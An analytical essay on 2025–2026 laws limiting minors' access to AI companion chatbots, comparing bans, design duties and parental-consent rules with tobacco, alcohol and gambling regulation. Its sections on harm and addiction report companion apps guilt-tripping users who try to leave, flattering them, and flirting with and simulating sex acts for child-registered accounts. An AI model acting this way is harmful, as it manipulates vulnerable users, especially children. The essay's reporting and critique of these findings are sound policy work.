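In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, one of two chatbot bills before him. The law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes design requirements on operators of companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation may sue for at least $1,000.

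California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or putting agreement with the child ahead of factual accuracy, among other harms. Because a language model composes a new reply each time, no company can be certain that its chatbot will never agree with a child who is wrong. On a strict reading, the bill would have prevented companies from offering children almost any companion chatbot.

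In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's aim but said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He added that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping them away from it would not prepare them for a world full of it. A better definition in the bill might answer his first objection. The second would count against any general ban, but it is much weaker against a ban on simulated girlfriends.

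In September 2026 Newsom signed a further law that, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The law avoids the impossible standard in AB 1064 because a company has to show that it looked for dangers and dealt with them, rather than prove that none remain. How much it protects children will depend on what the auditors accept.

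States have also used older laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

### New York's list of barred features

New York went further than California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026. Minors may still use chatbots, but from 1 January 2027 companies may not give them any of twelve "unsafe" features. Of two early reports, Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, came closer to the statute by describing a duty to block harmful features. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*, presented the law as a ban on chatbots that pretend to be human or a child's boyfriend.

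The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes some predictable prohibitions. A chatbot may not promote suicide or disordered eating, produce sexually explicit material for a minor, or encourage a child to keep their conversations secret. Other prohibitions affect ordinary use. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, present anything as its own opinion, suggest that it has a professional relationship with the minor, or use personal matters the minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier.

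The chatbot also must not suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional. This could rule out a history lesson in which students interview a chatbot playing Julius Caesar, or interactive fiction in which a chatbot plays a part. The state's attorney general may write regulations, which might settle such cases.

The law makes no exception for parental consent, so parents can decide whether their child uses a chatbot but cannot restore the longer memory that Cruz wanted them to be able to choose. Here, a design requirement can limit parental choice as firmly as a ban.

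The law will also affect adults, because a company may offer the barred features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be minors. It must therefore check everyone's age or remove the features for everyone. It may accept a user's claim to be under 18 but not a claim to be an adult. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer at least one method of checking age that does not rely on government identification, and that they had only about two months to prepare. The attorney general may seek up to $25,000 per violation, a tenth of the maximum in the GUARD Act, and may also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

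### How the definitions treat an ordinary chatbot

A 15-year-old might use ChatGPT for her homework and, late at night, tell it that she has no friends. Definitions of "AI companion" differ on whether she is talking to one.

The first version of the GUARD Act defined a companion as a chatbot that gave human-like replies and that its maker had designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, therapy, or emotional or "interpersonal" interaction. The word "interpersonal" was broad enough to cover almost any conversation, but a company could argue that it had designed its product for work and study, regardless of how teenagers used it.

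The definition in the reported version depends more on what the chatbot does. To count as a companion, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meet one of two other conditions. The first is that it persistently expresses affection, or engages in interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". An app that plays a devoted boyfriend is plainly a companion. ChatGPT might be one too if it answers the girl warmly every night, because she has made an emotional disclosure. EFF calls the new definition narrower but unclear at the margins.

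California's SB 243 applies to chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers past conversations could well qualify, even if most people use it to write emails. The law exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the law imposes fairly light duties, covering too many chatbots does little harm.

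New York's law covers any generative AI system that takes part in conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it serves as a companion. That includes ChatGPT. There are exceptions for narrow tools, such as a shop's customer service bot that cannot discuss anything else. The Business Council opposed an earlier version on behalf of New York employers in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, and warned that it would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The law doesn't require such a ban, but a company might prefer turning minors away to having to remove twelve features reliably.

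A behavioural definition also makes a ban more like a design duty. Under the GUARD Act, a company could keep its teenage users by giving them a version of the chatbot that never behaves like a companion. This would meet much of what New York requires. The main difference would be for apps whose whole purpose is companionship, since they would have little left to offer teenagers.

Companies lobby over individual phrases in these definitions because so much depends on them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. The tobacco industry similarly backed bills containing provisions that suited it. A company may also fairly object to a careless definition, so each exemption has to be judged by what it would leave uncovered.

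### Rules outside the United States

Other governments have mostly extended their internet rules to chatbots. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to prevent under-18s from accessing sexual material and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The codes restrict what chatbots provide, unlike Australia's social media law, which keeps under-16s from having accounts.

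Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share material with each other, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap.

The European Union's AI Act forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if a parent agrees. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

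### The American measures compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026 and uses the latest text described above for each measure.

| Measure | Status | Kind of rule | Chatbots covered | Can a parent override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Sale ban, with disclosure duties and two new crimes | Companions for the ban; nearly all for the rest | No |
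| CHATBOT Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Consent rule and design duty | Chatbots generally | Yes, by consenting; a family account also lets parents relax settings |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Design duty | Chatbots generally | Senators disagreed about memory |
| KIDS Act, chatbot provisions | Passed by the House | Design duty | Chatbots generally | No |
| California SB 243 | In force | Design duty | Companions, defined by what they are capable of | No |
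| California AB 1064 | Vetoed | Sale ban on chatbots that fail a safety standard | Companions | No |
| California's 2026 audit law | Signed | Design duty, with risk assessments and audits | Chatbots generally | No |
| New York's 2026 law | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Design duty | Nearly all, except narrow tools | No |

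## The tobacco, alcohol and gambling comparison in the chatbot debate

Whether parents should be able to override these rules depends partly on what a chatbot resembles. Few people want to let minors buy cigarettes with a parent's consent, or to ban minors from borrowing library books.

### Who makes the comparison

In July 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for a minimum age for social media by comparing it with the minimum ages for driving and buying alcohol. She admitted that the limit would not be foolproof, and expected habits to change slowly, as they had with seat belts and drink-driving. Her argument was about social media, but the same rule may end up covering chatbots. *Ursula von der Leyen pledges EU-wide social media ban for children* (Rankin, 2026) reports that an expert panel wanted to keep under-13s off "social media plus", which includes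 chatbots and video games with similar features. By September a draft EU law covered under-15s' use of chatbots, according to TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026). The EU could therefore restrict chatbots because of a comparison between social media and alcohol, before anyone has shown that chatbots resemble either.

In the United States the comparison comes mainly from scholars who regard AI companions as a public health problem. *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026) is the transcript of a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. One speaker, the health law professor Sara Gerke, compared young people's distress at losing a chatbot to drug and alcohol addiction. Asked to choose one rule to impose the next morning, all three panellists chose an age limit.

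Opponents of restrictions contrast AI with the same products. A writer for Townhall, a conservative American website, argues that restricting AI is not like barring children from alcohol or illegal drugs, because AI can benefit them. Gambling comes up less often, but it may be the closest of the three precedents because the harm a game does depends heavily on its design.

### A ban presented as a recall

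Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has developed the public health argument furthest. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) sorts the harms of AI companions into three layers. The first is missing safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages suicide or engages a minor in sexual role play. The second is design that keeps people talking, such as a human voice, an invented life story and constant flattery. The third is the loss of practice with other people. Teenagers learn to get on with others partly through quarrels and embarrassment, which they don't experience with a companion that is always available and approving.

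The third layer matters most to the case for a ban. Better safeguards could address the first layer and a design duty could address the second, but even a polite, honest and safe companion might replace friends. Bernstein thinks a broad legal duty of loyalty to users might also address this problem, though more slowly than keeping minors away from companions.

In Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), Bernstein recommended banning minors' access, just as regulators keep harmful drugs off the market. By the following May she was arguing that "ban" is the wrong word. American agencies can order a manufacturer to withdraw a dangerous car part or medical device, though most manufacturers act before they are ordered to, and the product can return once it is safe. In her view the GUARD Act works the same way, because it removes only chatbots that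 simulate human relationships, and only for minors. A company could still offer minors a customer service bot or a redesigned companion.

She also argues that no company can safely go first in making its companion less flattering, because it would lose users to rivals that didn't. A rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage. She thinks delay is harmful too, because children will become attached to particular companions and companies will come to rely on the income. An update that changed companions' personalities has already distressed adult users of the companion app Replika.

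The argument about competition is sound, but it supports any uniform rule, including a design duty. The comparison with recalls is weaker. A recalled car can return to the road once its brakes are fixed, but under the GUARD Act a company could not offer minors an AI companion even if it had proved the companion safe and good for them. The chatbot would have to stop behaving like a companion. Bernstein points out that over a third of applications for new drugs receive a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that reapply eventually get approval. That process needs an agency to judge the second application, and she acknowledges that no agency has such authority over companions. California's vetoed AB 1064 was closer to a recall, since it barred only chatbots that failed a safety standard.

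Bernstein also expects the word "recall" to answer the charge of paternalism. She argues that people fear a government that manages their private lives but accept that a manufacturer must not sell unsafe goods. A recall puts the restriction on the seller, but its purpose is still to protect the customer, as with a ban on cigarette sales. Paternalism towards children needs little defence. The harder objection is that the law overrules their parents. The comparison with unsafe goods helps her a little here, because nobody thinks parents should be able to consent to a faulty car seat. But no parent wants one, whereas some have carefully considered reasons for wanting their child to use an AI companion.

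### Parents or companies as gatekeepers

Bernstein rejects consent rules for a reason she gave earlier in *Gatekeeping Screen Time*, an article about social media and games. The article divides laws on children's technology into two models. Under the "Tech Liability Model", the company must protect children by changing its product or refusing them accounts. Under the "Parent Gatekeeper Model", the company must give parents the means to consent, supervise or set limits, and protection then depends on what the parents do. Sale bans and design duties belong to the first model, and consent rules to the second.

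Bernstein thinks companies prefer the second model because it shifts the blame. Tobacco companies told courts for decades that smokers had chosen to smoke. When the dangers became known, they also sold filtered cigarettes as a remedy, though these were just as harmful. She sees parental controls as the technology industry's version of the filter. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Instagram, publicly supported a law that would require parents to approve younger teenagers' app downloads.

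This suspicion is reasonable, because the tobacco industry appealed to parents in the hope of forestalling regulation. But a company's support for a rule only suggests that the rule is weak. Meta may also favour approval in app stores because Apple and Google would have to carry it out. The filter comparison assumes that parental controls protect children no better than filters protected smokers, which Bernstein needs to prove.

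Her conclusion is more moderate than the two models suggest. She supports giving parents control if legislators impose duties on companies first or at the same time. She warns that if parental control comes first, companies will say nothing more is needed, as the tobacco industry said of its youth programmes.

### The case for leaving it to parents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes both the ban and the comparison behind it. Ambrose, who works there, argues that research has clearly linked smoking to cancer and underage drinking to poor health, but has not shown that chatbots do harm on a similar scale. Ambrose also argues that chatbots differ greatly from one another, while all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals.

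ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) recommends better parental controls instead of bans. Ambrose suggests letting parents limit a chatbot's flattery, its rewards and the time a child spends with it. She also proposes a "child flag", a setting parents turn on once in a phone or computer. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child, and adults would not have to prove their age. The flag would be an efficient way to help parents who have decided to block access, but it would not protect children whose parents never turn it on.

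ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill does not let parents consent or register a child's account. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* adds that the bill treats a 17-year-old like a small child and ignores a parent who has tested and approved a product. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* raises both parental and free speech objections. Its description of the bill fits the first version, which covered far more chatbots than the version the committee approved.

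EFF argues that even the narrower bill would frustrate some parents. A family might want an AI companion to help an isolated teenager practise conversation, or a soldier posted abroad might set up an AI storyteller for a young child. These examples make a stronger case than a general appeal to parents' rights because they show how a parent could know something that Congress does not.

The committee's version of the ban leaves ordinary chatbots available to minors and does not punish a parent who shares an account. The Townhall writer therefore overstates its reach in objecting that the government would be telling parents they may not let a child use AI even under supervision. Conservatives are divided. Hawley wrote the ban, while Cruz voted to send it to the full Senate but prefers parental consent. Cruz says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill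 Giving Parents Control* that his CHATBOT Act would "put parents back in control".

EFF also objects to that bill. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that every company would have to build the same system of supervision, though families differ in how much independence they give a teenager. Reason Foundation also worries that the bill would fix one design in law. EFF's two positions are consistent, since it wants families to choose both whether a child uses a chatbot and how to supervise that use. But a choice of products helps a parent little if a 14-year-old can open an account elsewhere without asking. EFF would rely on regulators to punish deceptive companies and enforce existing privacy law, but regulators usually act after a child has been harmed.

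### Teenagers' privacy from their parents

Parents and teenagers may also want different things. The CHATBOT Act's family account, which is optional for teenagers, would give a parent a full record of the teenager's conversations and tools to analyse them. It would also alert the parent if the teenager tried to bypass the controls. EFF notes that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and that the stored conversations would attract hackers and lawyers.

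Ambrose, who generally favours parental control, shares part of this worry. Young people ask chatbots about sexuality, illness and relationships because they are afraid to ask at home. A complete record of these conversations could expose a child to a parent who does not care about the child's interests, and older teenagers need some room to work out who they are.

Bernstein argues from the same concern that barring everyone under 16 from social media may intrude less on teenagers' privacy than requiring parental consent. A ban treats all of them alike, while a consent rule can make an account depend on a family quarrel about gender identity, sexual development or politics. This is a good argument against detailed supervision, but it is less convincing as a defence of a ban, because a teenager whose parents would have agreed loses the choice altogether.

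Teenagers are less hostile to consent rules than some of their own advocates are. In a 2023 Pew survey that Bernstein cites, 46% supported requiring a parent's consent for a social media account and 25% opposed it. They were evenly split on time limits. Bernstein suspects that they expect to win a single argument about having an account but dread arguing every day about how long they can use it.

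### What studies say about harm

Most research on minors and chatbots measures use, and there is little on the effects. In 2025 Pew found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that about a third had used AI companions for personal purposes such as friendship or emotional support. Common Sense also found that about a third of the teenagers who use companions find them at least as satisfying as real friends, which Education Week (2025) overstates as more satisfying. Neither version would show that anyone was worse off.

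In a 2025 test by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, adults used Character.AI accounts registered to children, and the chatbots flirted with them and simulated sexual acts. Tests like this and the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides show that serious harm is possible, but not how many ordinary users it affects.

The evidence is thinnest on whether AI companions displace friends, the harm that only a ban would fully address. The American Psychological Association has warned that they may, mostly on the basis of what psychologists know about friendship in general. Bernstein writes that early research shows young people with poor social skills retreating to chatbots, but she cites a newspaper article and the association's warning, not a study that followed teenagers over time. She also cites an estimate that lacking social connection is as bad for health as smoking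 fifteen cigarettes a day, which is relevant to chatbots only if they cause loneliness, the point in dispute. Young Americans' time with friends has fallen steeply since 2003, about two decades before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots cannot have started the decline.

Studies of adults provide stronger evidence but are harder to apply to minors. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) followed nearly 1,000 adults for four weeks, and very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. Bernstein cites the study as finding that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, but participants largely decided how much to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. By contrast, 3% of student Replika users in a 2024 study said the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. They too were adults, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have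 happened without the app.

Ambrose is right that the harm to minors has not been established in the way the harm from cigarettes has, but her conclusion is too reassuring. Teenagers have used these products for only a few years, so nobody could have measured the long-term effects, and smoking took decades to cause most of its deaths. Parliament restricted boys' smoking in 1908 without good evidence, and Britain acknowledged that raising its lottery age in 2021 was a precaution. Precedent therefore allows legislators to act on suspected harm, as long as they do not claim that it has been established.

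Her second objection, that chatbots differ from one another, is a reason to define the product narrowly rather than leave it unrestricted. Gambling law has long treated slot machines differently from raffles, and Germany lets 16-year-olds buy beer but not spirits. Ambrose and Bernstein agree that more evidence is necessary. Ambrose wants Congress to pay for research, and Bernstein wants companies to report harmful incidents and hours of use. Bernstein's proposal would probably produce answers sooner, because companies already have much of the data.

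### Whether companions are addictive

Bernstein's best evidence of manipulative design comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of what companions say when a user tries to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and then tested such replies on adults. Replies that used guilt, pleading or hints of something left unsaid made people continue chatting after saying goodbye up to 14 times as much as a neutral reply did. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

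That is strong evidence that the trick delays goodbyes, but not that it causes addiction. The study did not follow people to see whether they came back against their own wishes, gave up other activities or suffered when they stopped. Gerke and Bernstein use the word "addiction" more freely than this research justifies. Ambrose is too strict when she implies that the word applies only to products with a proven medical effect like that of nicotine. Gambling involves no drug, yet some people cannot stop, and the World Health Organization has recognised a gaming disorder since 2018.

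Ambrose also defends flattery by arguing that users prefer it. She cites a 2026 experiment in *Science* in which people preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad. This finding supports her opponents' case more than hers, because it gives a reason to distrust what users prefer. She also notes that only 9% of replies were flattering in one study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. At that rate, a teenager who received 50 replies in an evening would still get four or five flattering ones.

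Adolescents may be more susceptible than adults. Bernstein explains that the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop early, while the part that governs self-control matures only in the mid-twenties. If that alone justified an age limit, the limit would be about 25. The American campaigns for a drinking age of 21 met the same difficulty.

Chatbots differ from tobacco in that the law can more easily require companies to remove the dangerous part. Governments mostly left nicotine in cigarettes and restricted who could buy them, although New Zealand planned to cut nicotine levels. A company can quickly stop its chatbot from pleading with users who say goodbye, and the chatbot will still be useful. Evidence of manipulative design therefore supports a legal duty to change the design at least as much as it supports an age limit.

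### What a minor loses

A teenager who never smokes loses almost nothing, so a minimum age for tobacco is easy to defend even if it prevents little harm. For chatbots, the loss depends on which ones the law covers. Just after voting for the GUARD Act, Cruz praised the results that Alpha School in Texas had achieved by teaching with AI, according to Medill (2026). Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, feared that a generation would be cut off from tools that are improving fast. Both points are strong objections to a ban on general-purpose chatbots. They are much weaker against the committee's version, which would still let a pupil use an AI tutor, unless companies blocked minors from all their AI products for fear of the penalties.

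Minors would still lose something under a ban on companions alone, though less than under a broader ban. Ambrose stresses that companions are available in the middle of the night, when a troubled teenager may have nobody to talk to, and that much of rural America lacks mental health professionals. She reports that one in eight adolescents asks chatbots for mental health advice. That figure is evidence of demand but not of benefit, just as the surveys of companion use are not evidence of harm. Talking to a chatbot at night may keep a teenager safe until morning, but it may also stop her from waking a parent.

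Anyone who demands proof of harm before restricting companion chatbots should hold claims about their benefits to the same standard. At present neither side has good evidence on minors, but the possible mistakes are not equally serious. A legislator who bars a 17-year-old from a harmless companion deprives him of some pleasure and perhaps some comfort, while one who leaves a dangerous companion on sale may contribute to a death. This difference supports caution about companions, but much less caution about a chatbot that explains algebra.

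### Whether parents can manage alone

Bernstein argues that parental controls have been tried for years on phones and social media and have failed. The tools are complicated and keep changing, children find ways around them, and parents grow tired of arguing. Mothers do most of this work. In Pew's research, about four in ten parents found it hard to manage their teenager's phone use. Many parents also fear that a child without social media will have no friends, a problem no family can solve by itself.

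Her main evidence is that teenagers' screen time kept rising while controls were available. Like a before-and-after study with no comparison group, this doesn't show whether screen time would have risen faster without the controls, or whether the families that used them did better than the rest. The fear of isolation also doesn't fully apply to chatbots, because friends don't make plans on companion apps that a girl could miss, as they do on Instagram.

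Companions are also harder for parents to monitor than social media. At the Brookings discussion, Bernstein pointed out that a parent usually learns of a child's social media account because somebody else sees it. Nobody else sees a child's conversation with a chatbot, and there are far more apps to watch. Some of the parents whose children died had been attentive and still did not know about the conversations.

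The CHATBOT Act would remedy this by letting parents read the conversations, but that creates the privacy problem EFF describes. A parent who respects a teenager's privacy may miss a warning, while one who reads everything may drive the teenager to a secret account. Australia's social media ban similarly left more parents unaware of their children's use. Research on alcohol also found that knowing a child well does not tell a parent what a product will do. A signed consent form is therefore poor evidence of supervision, though this does not show that parents' judgement is worthless. For a cautious 16-year-old with a watchful father, it may be better than a statute.

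### Whether a limit would reduce use, and whose

Bernstein answers the objection about evasion by saying that a law need not stop every child, because a company that fails to check ages would be breaking it whether or not a particular minor got in. She would act against foreign companies through app stores, which could remove unlawful apps, and payment firms, which the United States has already used against online gambling sites. These measures are practical but would not reach a free companion chatbot on a website. She also said on the panel that users who notice safeguards on one platform move to another. She meant this to show how little parents can see, but it is equally a problem for her ban.

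The precedents offer mixed evidence. Finland's age limit on slot machines greatly reduced play among 12- to 16-year-olds, but those machines were in public places, not in children's homes. Online age limits have so far had much less effect, and a child can replace an AI companion more easily than a social network.

The best-known results may also have limited relevance to children. The strongest evidence on American drinking and tobacco ages concerns people aged 18 to 20, whose parents could not forbid them to buy either product. Children have less money, and their parents usually own the phone, so an age limit on chatbots might work better for them. But many chatbots are free, and the tobacco studies found little evidence that smoking fell among younger pupils. The Finnish study covers a more relevant age group, but a product less comparable to chatbots.

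The GUARD Act covers everyone under 18, while the European proposals set the limit at 13 or 15. A nine-year-old is more likely than a 17-year-old to mistake a companion chatbot for a person, but the 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy and choice. The age limits on tobacco, alcohol and gambling provide no evidence that would settle where between those ages the limit for chatbots should fall.

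### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how these disputes affect one another. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers use an AI companion. Each year it does 21 units of harm and 3 units of good to each of 200 vulnerable users, and 1 unit of harm and 3 of good to each of the other 800. The average net harm is 2 units per user, although most users are better off. Suppose also that an unregulated substitute does each user 3 more units of harm, which raises the average net harm to 5.

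If the users who leave are typical, the net gain from a ban is

1,000 × *c* × (2 − 5*s*),

where *c* is the share of users who leave the companion and *s* is the share of those leavers who switch to the substitute. If half leave and a fifth of them switch, the gain is 1,000 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 500 units. If only a fifth leave, which is roughly the share of child account holders who lost their accounts in Australia's first three months, the gain falls to 200.

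Better compliance makes the ban's effect larger, but whether that effect is a gain or a loss depends on substitution. With these numbers, the benefit disappears if 40% of those who leave switch. In the American study of pornography sites, sites that ignored the law gained half of the time that users stopped spending on the restricted sites. At that rate, the ban would cause a net harm of 250 units. It would also do harm at any level of compliance if the companion did more good than harm on average.

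A parental consent rule changes which users leave. Suppose again that half of those whose parents refuse consent leave, and that a fifth of those who leave switch. Vulnerable users who leave then gain an average of 13.8 units each, and the others lose an average of 2.2.

| Rule | Vulnerable users who leave | Other users who leave | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Consent rule: parents refuse 150 vulnerable users and 200 others | 75 | 100 | 815 |
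| Consent rule: parents refuse 50 vulnerable users and 400 others | 25 | 200 | −95 |

A consent rule does better than the ban if parents can tell which children are at risk, because most children who benefit from chatbots can keep using them. It does worse than having no rule if the parents of vulnerable children are the least likely to refuse. Finland's experience with gambling makes this a real danger, since weekly gambling fell least among boys whose parents had little education and who had unemployment at home.

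A design duty that cut harm by a tenth for all 1,000 users, without reducing the benefits or driving anyone away, would gain as much as the ban in the first example. It would not reduce harm that comes from companionship itself.
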